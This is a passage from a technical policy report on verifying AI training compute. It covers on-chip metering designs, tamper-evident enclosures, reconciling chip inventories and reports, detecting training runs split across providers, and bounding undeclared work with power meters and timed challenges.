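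To obtain a licence, the block generates a nonce and sends it out through the chip's owner. An authoriser, such as a regulator, signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. Each nonce is a random 128-bit number, so an old licence can't be reused. Even after 36 trillion licences, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one at about 10^-25.

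The blocks would take up little of the chip. The signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 would be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks and against leaks through timing or power use. But even if each block needed three times as many, 10,000 blocks would take only 1.5% of the chip. The extra protection would probably add more to the work of design and testing than to the space used.

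Unlike most meters, this design sets a ceiling on use but keeps no record of actual use. The verifier can only add up the licences the authoriser has issued. Suppose the authoriser lets each of 20,000 chips perform 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. After 146 days, the verifier can tell from the authoriser's ledger that the chips performed at most about 10^26 operations. They may have performed far fewer, because a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off.

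The allowance may also be counted in a unit other than FLOP. A block may control addition circuits, but Petrie's simplest example is a switch that routes packets of data, so its allowance would count packets. Someone would then have to work out how many multiplications each packet represents. For an accurate ceiling in FLOP, the blocks would have to control the arithmetic circuits themselves, and auditors would have to confirm from the chip's layout that every arithmetic circuit is controlled by a block.

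In the main version, the blocks hold no secret key, so an attacker has none to extract. Without a key, the blocks also cannot sign a report. Adding a signing key would turn them into recording meters and bring back the risk that someone copies the key.

Petrie suggests putting the blocks where signals arrive with time to spare, to avoid slowing the chip down. Nobody has built the design, so its effect on speed remains untested. The administrative load would also be considerable, since a cluster of 20,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 200 million licences at every renewal.

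The design's main strength is redundancy. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic they control, then repeat this on each additional chip. Ansari worries that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single protective barrier around them. A flaw in the shared design could also affect every block at once, so Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block. Whoever controls the licences can shut down the chips, a power that a regulator does not need if it only wants to measure compute.

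### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The third design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described a separate secure processor, built into a protected chassis, that checks whether the chip's work complies with a set of rules. In later versions, this "guarantee processor" and the accelerator share an enclosure that detects tampering.

*Technical Options* favors placing the device on the data path into and out of the accelerator, which it calls an interlock. All outside data and instructions would pass through a part that the guarantee processor can read. The accelerator could then remain a black box, making it easier to use the same device with different makes of chip.

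However, traffic alone does not give an operation count. To get one, the guarantee processor would have to read the chip's performance counters, examine the programs sent to the chip or estimate the work from power use. A sealed enclosure makes the counters harder to tamper with, but it cannot correct one that was already inaccurate. One remedy is for the processor to repeat a random sample of the calculations. *Technical Options* suggests making it powerful enough to check one of the 192 groups on a Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the chip's capacity. The interlock could also attach operation counts to the data that chips exchange, which would help avoid counting the same work twice.

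#### Cost and speed

The cost depends partly on where the protected boundary lies, because data that cross it need encryption. *Technical Options* assumes about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. An H100 exchanges up to 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips:

900 × 10^9 bytes/s × 75 operations/byte ≈ 6.8 × 10^13 operations/s

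That is about 3% of the chip's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. The figure is 0.5% for PCIe, the slower connection to the rest of the server, and 11% for the chip's memory. An enclosure that holds both the chip and its memory would avoid the 11% overhead, and dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the other two. The estimates do not include any delay from routing data through another device, which Ansari calls an open engineering question.

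*Technical Options* roughly guesses that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong political backing.

#### The enclosure

The enclosure could have a fine conducting mesh in its walls, with sensors that detect changes in the mesh's electrical properties. The device could respond by permanently disabling the chip or by deleting its secret keys, so that it could no longer sign reports. Manufacturers already sell such enclosures for small cryptographic processors. An accelerator is harder to enclose because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through walls designed to block physical access.

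False alarms would also be expensive. If each of 20,000 enclosures had one every ten years, the data centre would have five or six a day. Deleting keys after each one would be a nuisance, and disabling the chip would destroy about a tenth of the cluster every year. Repairs are also a problem because technicians need to open machines that are supposed to stay shut. Larger enclosures are easier to design, but they are more likely to contain a part that breaks, and an attacker who opened one would reach many chips.

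Ansari thinks a single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks but warns that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure. *Technical Options* suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer given by at least two. It also recommends publishing the design, which would be difficult for a whole accelerator full of trade secrets but feasible for a small separate processor.

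An early version might replace the network card, which handles traffic between servers. It could be fitted to existing machines but would not capture data sent between chips over NVLink. It could read the accelerator's memory through PCIe, though a sophisticated operator might falsify those readings.

### The three designs compared

| | Existing counters with new firmware | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
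|---|---|---|---|
| What it can count | Operations, instructions, data movement, power use | An upper limit on the operations that each block controls | Traffic directly; operations from counters, programs or power use |
| Added hardware | None | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors for 10,000 blocks | A processor, an enclosure and probably encryption circuits |
| Effect on speed | Probably small | Untested | About 0.5% to 11% of chip capacity for encryption, depending on the boundary; other delays unknown |
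| Main point of failure | The firmware and its start-up check | A flaw common to all blocks, or arithmetic that bypasses them | The guarantee processor, or the counters it reads |
| State of development | Counters exist; secure metering does not | Design on paper | Early demonstration; no finished product |

Ansari recommends adapted counters for near-term domestic regulation where operators cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. This order makes sense for metering because adapted counters can start on existing chips, and guarantee processors can keep count without giving anyone the ability to turn chips off. Security blocks fit better in an agreement meant to enforce a limit.

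### Prototypes and timetables

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for technically plausible mechanisms that lack working prototypes.

FlexHEG has come closest to a working device. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting blog post whose projections start from early 2026, says an early prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024 and mentions about $4 million in funding that month. *Technical Options*, written in April 2025, says the existing prototype measures power at high resolution. That prototype therefore did not count operations inside the chip, and there is no prototype of a meter that does.

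The blog post found no active FlexHEG projects and suggested that progress had stalled because the hardware requires a lot of funding and may bring in little revenue. It identified two start-ups working on physical protection: Tamper Sec, whose components fit existing servers, and Earendil, which is developing hardware that destroys itself if tampered with. Their work could help with the enclosure. There is some commercial demand for that part because AI companies want to prevent the theft of their model weights, but there is no comparable market for a compute meter.

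The most widely cited timetable comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security, which they considered the main technical challenge. Ansari applies this estimate to on-chip metering and cites a further 4 years for deployment to become sufficiently widespread. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, so a programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

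*Technical Options* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Devices fitted to existing accelerators could be ready in 2 to 4 years if integration went smoothly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes hardware that stops a training run at a fixed number of operations, also expects a delay of several years because its plan depends on FlexHEG.

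These estimates assume that companies will make a serious effort, but they have shown little sign of doing so. *Technical Options* called for FlexHEG to be in large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction, and custom chips can no longer meet that date. AI could speed up the engineering, as the blog post notes, but factories would still have to make the chips and developers would have to replace the ones they own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that early versions may have to compromise on security, so rival states may not accept the first meters.

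### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

One objection to all three designs is that no chip is tamper-proof. O'Gara and colleagues use that term only for protection that no relevant attacker can defeat, and *Technical Options* accepts that states can probably break the best enclosures available today. The case for on-chip metering would be weak if a meter had to withstand every attack.

The usual reply is that a meter only has to be tamper-evident. A verifier is looking for large amounts of hidden computation, so it can tolerate a few altered chips as long as it would almost certainly detect thousands. CNAS considers this level of protection a promising and relatively feasible next step, and potentially sufficient where occasional inspections are possible.

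Arithmetic supports the reply. In the earlier example, a developer ran a secret project on 2,000 of its 20,000 chips and performed 10^25 operations in 146 days. To hide that work, it would have to alter 2,000 meters. An inspector who examined 50 chips at random would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the inspector recognised tampering only half the time, the chance of catching the developer would still be about 92%. With 200 altered chips, a sample of 50 would include one only about 40% of the time, but those chips could hide no more than about 10^24 operations in the same period.

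The calculation holds only if inspectors can choose freely from a complete list of chips. A domestic regulator can probably insist on this, but a rival state may refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The traces must also be reliable. *Technical Options* mentions that some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, and suggests combining different kinds of seal with the cameras that data centres already have.

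An inspector may discover the tampering months after the developer has finished training the model. That delay is acceptable if the purpose is to deter cheating through the risk of exposure, but not if it is to prevent the model from existing. *Technical Options* says that prevention requires the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker can get past the controls.

Seals protect only against physical attacks. Someone who exploits a firmware flaw can change a meter's readings without opening the enclosure, and can repeat the attack on every chip with little extra effort. Inspecting a sample of the seals would not detect this, because all 20,000 would be intact. Tamper evidence therefore has to be combined with firmware that outsiders can examine and the maker can fix quickly.

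The hardest case is a meter that was already faulty when it was sealed. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because a hidden change during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run. Inspectors would then find no signs of tampering on thousands of chips that all undercounted in the same way. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that none is sufficient alone, and recommended several layers of defence.

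One such layer is to take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design, as Petrie suggests. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes are harder to find as chips grow more complex. Two states that distrust each other's factories would therefore also want readings from outside the chip, such as the data centre's power consumption, taken with instruments the chip's maker did not supply.

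## Combining reports from thousands of chips

Each meter counts the work of one chip, so to measure a training run that uses thousands, the verifier must add up the chips' reports, decide which hours belonged to the run, and make sure that no chip is missing. If 2,000 of the 20,000 H100s in the running example send no reports for 146 days, the total omits about 7 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, those hours amount to 10^25 FLOP, which equals the European threshold for a whole model.

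### From chip reports to a figure for one run

The bookkeeping has four steps:

1. The prover declares its chips, and the verifier lists them in an inventory with each chip's public key, model, owner and location.
2. Each chip sends a signed report for every period, such as a week, and the verifier ticks the reports off against the inventory.
3. The prover assigns each chip's hours to a declared use, such as a particular training run.
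4. The verifier adds up the declared hours and compares them with capacity, which is the number of chips in the inventory multiplied by the hours in the period.

Suppose the developer divides its chips among several uses, and 2,000 of them send nothing. After 146 days, the account might look like this:

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training one large model | 42.0 |
| Inference for customers | 16.0 |
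| Weather simulation | 3.0 |
| Idle time and repairs | 2.1 |
| **Total declared** | **63.1** |
| **Capacity of 20,000 chips** | **70.1** |
| **Unexplained** | **7.0** |

At 40% utilisation, the training run comes to about 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips count operations, the verifier can add up their counts for those hours instead of assuming a utilisation rate. The verifier can detect the missing 7 million hours only by comparing the reports with capacity, which requires the inventory.

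For the third step, Baker and colleagues suggest that a chip's system software sign a certificate for each workload, stating how many chip-hours the workload took. A prover that withheld a certificate would have chip-hours it could not account for. As a further safeguard, each chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued.

The verifier also needs a rule for missing reports. A cautious rule would count each one as a week of computing at peak speed until the prover explained it. In the example, this would add 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to the account, which should give the developer a strong reason to get the chips reporting again.

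### Where the inventory comes from

Reconciliation detects undeclared use of listed chips, but not the use of chips that were never added to the inventory. An unlisted chip adds nothing to reported use or capacity, so the account still balances.

Baker and colleagues propose looking for unlisted chips by checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Chips already in use would be harder to cover, although a verifier could perhaps trace many of them. Owners of only a few chips might be exempt. A list of chips and data centres is less sensitive than a record of their use, because it contains no model weights or algorithms. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

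Small gaps can add up. A prover might hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP on listed chips and the same amount on unlisted ones, for a total of 10^25. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. Their methods are meant to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, so the 2,000 chips in the example are near the lower end.

### Whether the declared work explains the hours

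A prover that reports every chip can still overstate how long a declared run took and use the difference for something else. One check that Baker and colleagues propose starts from the computation that the model required:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP an hour in BF16. If the declared model required 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, it will attribute 42.1 million chip-hours to the run. But if the developer achieved 48%, the run took only 35.1 million, leaving 7 million for other work. The error of eight percentage points therefore hides as much chip time as 2,000 missing chips would over about 3,500 hours.

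Assuming 48% as a precaution would leave an honest developer that achieved 40% unable to explain 7 million hours of legitimate work. Baker and colleagues would base the assumption on what is achievable in practice, and suggest that the verifier could help less efficient provers improve their software. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which rival states may not want to share.

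Attested operation counts leave the verifier much less to guess. At 48% utilisation, the chips would have performed 7.2 × 10^25 operations in the 42.1 million hours. The verifier would see that this was 1.2 × 10^25 more than the model required and could ask what the extra operations were for.

### Work that is not AI

The formula does not work for a weather simulation, because the verifier has no model whose training compute it could calculate. AI chips can run simulations and other scientific programs, but if the verifier accepts such entries without evidence, the prover can use them to hide as much other computation as it likes. At 40% utilisation, the 3 million hours listed as weather simulation in the table could instead be 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP of other work.

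Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could move such work to chips that do not specialise in AI, or use neural networks for the task so that the checks for AI apply. Otherwise, the verifier needs a method suited to the program. A long simulation can save its state at intervals, and the verifier can repeat a few randomly chosen stretches. For a program that screens thousands of possible drugs, the verifier can repeat the analysis for a random sample. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to check because the verifier can quickly confirm from the output that the work took place. If the work is not sensitive, the prover can show it to the verifier.

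Implausible claims would also invite questions, for example if an AI company said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather modeling. Since each kind of program may need its own verification method, limiting non-AI work in the largest AI clusters would probably be cheaper than verifying all of it.

### Double counting

Double counting can make the measured total too high. It can also make the amount of declared work too high, which leaves room to hide other work.

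#### Work passed between chips

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip keeps a single total and adds any total it receives, B arrives at 3,000. A then adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

To avoid this, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that the guarantee processor, the secure processor beside each chip, keep a separate entry for every chip that has contributed. When a chip sends data, it attaches its list. The recipient adds any entries it lacks and, where both lists have a figure for the same chip, keeps the higher one. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B.

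Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list for 20,000 chips would take about 560 kilobytes and one for a million chips about 30 megabytes. Both are small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The lists also stay up to date as the work proceeds, so there is no need for a final round of collection, which could be disrupted if chips went offline.

This tally shows how much work could have contributed to a particular output, such as a finished model. It could reveal that supposedly separate projects were parts of one large run, because data passing between them would carry the earlier counts. Each chip must first restart to clear its memory and set its count to zero. After that, all its operations count towards any data it sends, even operations unrelated to those data.

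The tally can also be too low. *Technical Options* says it may miss work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training data. The European guidelines count the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data, so a developer could not always use the tally as its legal figure.

Data from outside the cluster may contain the results of earlier computation. The guarantee processor could record a hash of such data, and an auditor could later confirm that they had inspected data with that hash. Another option is to delay outside data. If a run could use no more than 10^26 FLOP and its results could not enter another run for three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP through successive runs would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter immediately, as long as the log recorded their total.

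#### Work that a chip repeats

Recomputing activations makes the metered total higher than the model's own training compute. With full recomputation, the chips perform about 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model whose own training compute is 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Baker and colleagues would limit how many hardware operations a prover may claim for each operation the model requires. If the limit allowed full recomputation, a developer that did none could disguise 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP of other work, twice the European threshold, as recomputation. The verifier could prevent this by forbidding recomputation, but training would become substantially less efficient. The restriction would have little effect on inference, which does not normally involve recomputation.

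A prover might also claim to have run the same job more often than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier look for near-identical submissions and expect the prover to store and reuse results where that is reasonable. They consider unnecessary calculations in declared code harder to deal with.

### Proving which chips formed a cluster

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to control which chips can work together. One is a fixed set, a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The other gives each chip a cryptographic identity, which other chips check before exchanging data with it, and caps the number of chips each chip can connect to. A regulator or another trusted body could adjust the cap. If the verifier only needs to know a cluster's size, the identities are enough without the cap.

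*Technical Options* explains how encryption could confirm a declared cluster:

1. The prover declares which chips will send data to which others, using their device identities.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the chips to which it will send data. It can look them up in a local table or request them from an outside authority, which then learns the cluster's layout before work begins.
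3. Each processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with the recipients' public keys and sends it to them.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follow.

A chip outside the declared group does not receive the session keys, so it cannot read the traffic. Network switches that perform arithmetic on data in transit would also need guarantee processors and keys. For an agreement between rival states, each state could monitor the manufacture of the devices and publish its own table of public keys, so that others could check whether the tables match.

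Existing hardware supports only part of this scheme. The H100 has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink would need similar circuits. Without them, chips could challenge each other to prove their identities at random moments, which would be less secure. Data-centre management software can already show how a cluster is connected, but it may be too easy for a dishonest operator to tamper with. A network card or switch has information only about its immediate neighbours.

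Baker and colleagues suggest that a cluster's main processor list every chip's identity in each workload certificate, so that an added or missing chip would be apparent.

Evidence about which chips belong to a cluster is easier to falsify than evidence from meters. A developer has to alter the meter on every chip whose work it wants to hide, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to connect clusters that appear separate, and random inspections would probably miss so few. A verifier should therefore treat cluster size as supporting evidence and still count the work on every chip.

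### Failed chips and mixed hardware

Large clusters do not keep the same chips for long. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1. At that rate, about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the running example would have about 1,400 failures over 146 days. Some would require only a repair, but many might require replacing the chip.

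If chips report weekly, a chip that fails leaves at most a week of work unreported. Even if all 1,400 failures destroyed a chip, the missing reports would cover at most about 0.3% of the total hours. It would be more serious if a chip reported as failed kept working somewhere else. The verifier should therefore keep a failed chip in the inventory until an inspector confirms its destruction, and should list spare chips as soon as they arrive.

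Replacing broken chips is a particular problem for fixed sets. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can securely update the list of permitted chips to include a replacement.

If a cluster contains different kinds of chip, adding up their hours is misleading. Rahman converts them to H100-equivalents based on their peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, so an A100, an older Nvidia chip, counts as about 0.32 of an H100. This ratio does not apply to 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 does not support. Operation counts are a better common unit if all manufacturers define an operation the same way in their meters. O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely identify different kinds of device within a single system as another open question.

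### Runs split between sites and providers

A verifier can add up signed reports from any number of locations, but it is difficult to work out whether chips at different sites contributed to the same model. O'Gara and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem, since it is already hard to establish the boundaries of one cluster, and a run might involve several clusters in different countries.

According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can fairly easily detect a run split among its own data centres because it has all the records. If the developer uses several companies, somebody has to combine their data.

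*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that training runs split up to avoid a legal threshold can probably be detected. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies know their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Each company would flag a job as possible training if its total computation, its rate of computation or the bandwidth between its machines were high enough. The limit on total computation would be far below the legal threshold, such as 10^24 operations for a threshold of 10^26, so that parts of a split run would still be flagged. The next step is to add up a customer's flagged jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran in parallel while exchanging large amounts of data.

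Dividing a run into successive jobs does not change the rate of computation. Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP over three years requires about 10^18 FLOP/s, the output of roughly 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. A limit based on the European threshold would be equivalent to only about 270 H100s, and the system would presumably flag many more ordinary customers.

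Parallel jobs are harder to judge. In conventional training, the parts of a run exchange updates about as large as the model after each step. Seferis and Fist expect these transfers to stay large and regular even if they shrink a thousandfold. They identify one case in which their method fails, which is when the parts can train almost independently.

Decentralised training has advanced since the experiments they cite, which used models of up to one billion parameters. Among published runs of a leading low-communication method, the largest Rahman found trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes the training of another model, INTELLECT-1, across sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and concludes that detection will be difficult unless cloud companies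 share information.

Rahman's simulations suggest that distributed training could exceed every existing compute threshold using clusters too small for any proposed monitoring rule to cover. The simulations extrapolate well beyond published experiments, but they weaken the case for relying on data traffic to find parallel runs. The case for detecting successive jobs is stronger because that detection depends on the amount of computation and the customer's identity.

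Seferis and Fist's method also depends on each cloud company's ability to recognise possible training on its own machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Seferis and Fist reply that a rough classification is enough, because a disguise can add activity but cannot reduce the computation that training requires. This seems reasonable for very large jobs if inspectors can handle the false alarms. The method covers only rented chips, because a developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to monitor it.

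An inventory with attested reports would cover both kinds of chip and let a verifier add up a developer's use across providers without relying on traffic patterns. Seferis and Fist accept that hardware attestation may become necessary if nearly independent training proves practical. Rahman considers chip registries especially effective against distributed runs, which are less efficient and so need more chips in total. But a registry identifies who owns chips without showing what they are used for, and Rahman cautions that a regulator who finds one site may still be unable to prove it is part of a larger run.

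## Checking a reported total from outside the chip

Signed reports cannot show that a meter was already faulty when it left the factory. A verifier who distrusts the chip or its maker therefore wants a second measurement that does not come from the chip's counters. Baker and colleagues treat sensors outside the chip as a separate layer of verification, which inspectors could add to chips already in use.

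Researchers have tested two kinds of outside check on real accelerators. One measures a physical effect of computing, mainly the electricity the chip draws. The other sends the chip a problem and times the answer.

### Power sensors

An operator could forge or replay a chip's own power readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe picks up the current's magnetic field, and its readings never pass through the operator's software. But the verifier needs physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

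Meter placement involves a tradeoff between cost and accuracy. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but they would also measure the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. The verifier would have to subtract all of these, and each subtraction adds error. Metering every chip avoids the subtraction but requires thousands of meters and perhaps redesigned servers. Metering the units that distribute power to each server is a compromise.

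Outside meters also need protection, and Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could also compare the readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. To protect the prover's secrets, inspectors could read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of the meters for unauthorised functions.

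### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter seems a natural way to count operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, examines how well this works against a dishonest prover. It starts from a simple model:

P = rF + P0

- P is the power the chip draws, in watts (joules per second).
- F is the number of operations it performs per second.
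- r is the energy each additional operation takes, in joules.
- P0 is the overhead, the power the chip would draw without computing. It includes current that leaks through idle circuits.

The meter measures only P. Suppose a hypothetical chip draws 300 watts, of which 100 watts are overhead and 200 watts go into arithmetic. The chip performs 10^14 operations per second if each operation takes 2 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), or 2 × 10^14 if each takes 1 pJ, and the meter reading is the same in both cases. For 20,000 such chips running for 146 days, the total would be either 2.5 × 10^25 or 5.0 × 10^25 operations, a difference of two and a half times the European threshold.

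The energy per operation varies because it depends on what happens inside the circuits:

r = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, N is the number of operations completed per cycle, and V is the voltage. Clock speed does not appear because a faster clock raises the power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion. It still matters indirectly, since chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster.

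The study measured these effects on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. It ran matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, input values and data location. Energy per operation differed by a factor of 13.5 between the most and least energy-intensive formats. Input values changed it by a factor of 1.9, because some numbers cause more transistors to switch than others. Data location changed it by only 4%, though it would probably matter more for work that spends much of its time fetching data. The researchers could not vary the voltage on this platform, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 from the physics of the device. Across all 60 combinations, energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 pJ per operation.

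Baker and colleagues propose treating a power reading as consistent with several possible workloads. The same reading might correspond to one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running one. The prover would then have to produce the results of one of those workloads. This is more realistic than expecting a single answer from each reading, but verification then depends largely on the method used to check the results.

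### How much undeclared work a power reading leaves open

The study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham expresses the remaining uncertainty as a single number, β (beta). It is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the power reading cannot exclude, as a share of what the chip could have done at full speed in the declared number format:

β = undeclared operations that cannot be excluded ÷ (peak FLOP/s in the declared format × seconds)

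A β of 0.1 means that undeclared work equal to a tenth of the chip's capacity could have gone undetected. β can exceed 1 because the undeclared work might use a faster format, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

Two limits determine β. The energy limit arises because the verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, and so cannot rule out undeclared work that fits within that margin. The capacity limit arises because undeclared work also needs time on the chip. If h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, β is the smaller of:

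- energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP0 ÷ (r_hidden × peak FLOP/s)
- capacity limit: (1 − h) × γ

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest plausible energy per undeclared operation, and ΔP0 is the uncertainty in the overhead. γ is the peak speed of the undeclared format divided by that of the declared one.

For declared 16-bit work on the A100, the measured energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. The least energy-intensive undeclared operation used 0.51 pJ, and the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. With these values, β is largest when the declared work uses 42% of capacity, where both limits equal 1.16. This worst case is uncomfortably close to ordinary practice, since the running example assumes 40% utilisation.

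The formula is deliberately pessimistic. It sets every unknown to its least favourable value, and a real chip may be unable to reach all of those values at once. The researchers therefore also looked for undeclared work that a real chip could do undetected. On a second A100, they compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same energy use, but only one run in each pair also contained undeclared work. The largest amount that passed the energy test was 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, provided the verifier knows only the power use and the declared number format. Both figures are far too high for a meter meant to detect a secret project on a tenth of a developer's chips.

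### What narrows the bound

The bound falls as the verifier learns more. Each row of the table is a step in the study and adds to the information in the rows above. The last column applies the A100 values to the running example of 20,000 H100s over 146 days, which could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations at their 16-bit peak. This conversion is only an illustration, because the study did not test H100s or give a bound for a whole facility.

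| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Equivalent in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 | 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Any undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as a measured piece of a language model | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
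| The overhead is that of a chip already in use, not a cold one | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Even the lowest figure is 1.5 times the European threshold for a single model. A trusted on-site reading of the overhead could reduce β further, to 0.030, which is about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the example.

Each step depends on a condition that may be hard to meet. Repeating the declared work achieves almost nothing unless the verifier also knows what clock speed the prover's chip ran at, because β otherwise stays at about 1. The chip could attest to its clock speed, the facility could fix it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. According to the study, none of these methods is deployable today.

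The verifier's chips must also behave like the prover's. Three more A100s were within 2–3% of the first, and the researchers assumed an error of 0.05 pJ per operation. If the error were 0.2 pJ, which might be realistic for chips from different makers, β after this step would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The largest proportional reduction in β, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that work the verifier cannot see uses at least 2.53 pJ per operation, rather than 0.51 pJ. The lower figure comes from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing useful. The higher one is the minimum the researchers measured for a layer of a real language model processing text in 8-bit arithmetic, though they do not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy. A more cautious assumption is that undeclared work must use 16-bit arithmetic, as frontier training is likely to do. That would reduce β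 from 1.16 to 0.66 without repeating the declared work, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with it.

All these figures assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work took place. A power meter cannot confirm that the work took place, so the verifier needs another method, such as re-execution. The experiments also read energy from the A100's internal counter, which the researchers trusted as a laboratory instrument. An external meter would add its own error and would include energy used for cooling and power conversion, which the internal counter leaves out. Results for a real data centre could therefore be worse.

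However, the study uses only the total energy over a period and ignores how the power rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that these changes can help reveal training. Power therefore looks more promising for identifying the kind of work than for measuring the amount.

### Timed challenges

A verifier can also test a chip by giving it a task with a deadline. If the chip returns a correct answer on time, it must have had enough free capacity for the task, unless other hardware did the calculation. If the answer is late, other work may have been competing for the same circuits or memory.

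An early use of timing was to check which code a chip was running. In *SAGE* (2022), a verifier sends a GPU a small program that calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the program's code. Altering the program either changes the checksum or slows the calculation noticeably. The method needs no security hardware in the GPU, but it relies on a trusted program on the host processor. It shows that particular code ran unaltered but doesn't measure how much work the chip did.

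Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, investigated whether timing could reveal how heavily a GPU is being used when neither the GPU nor its host is trustworthy. They built four probes and tested them on two Nvidia chips, the small T4 and the much larger H100. Three of the probes follow the same basic procedure:

1. The verifier creates a problem containing a nonce, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
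2. It sends the problem and starts a timer.
3. The GPU solves the problem and returns the answer.
4. The verifier checks the answer and records the time.
5. After several rounds, it compares the average time with a limit.

The limit follows from the rate at which the chip is supposed to solve problems. If the verifier expects at least two solutions per second, the average time per solution must not exceed half a second.

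#### Hash puzzles

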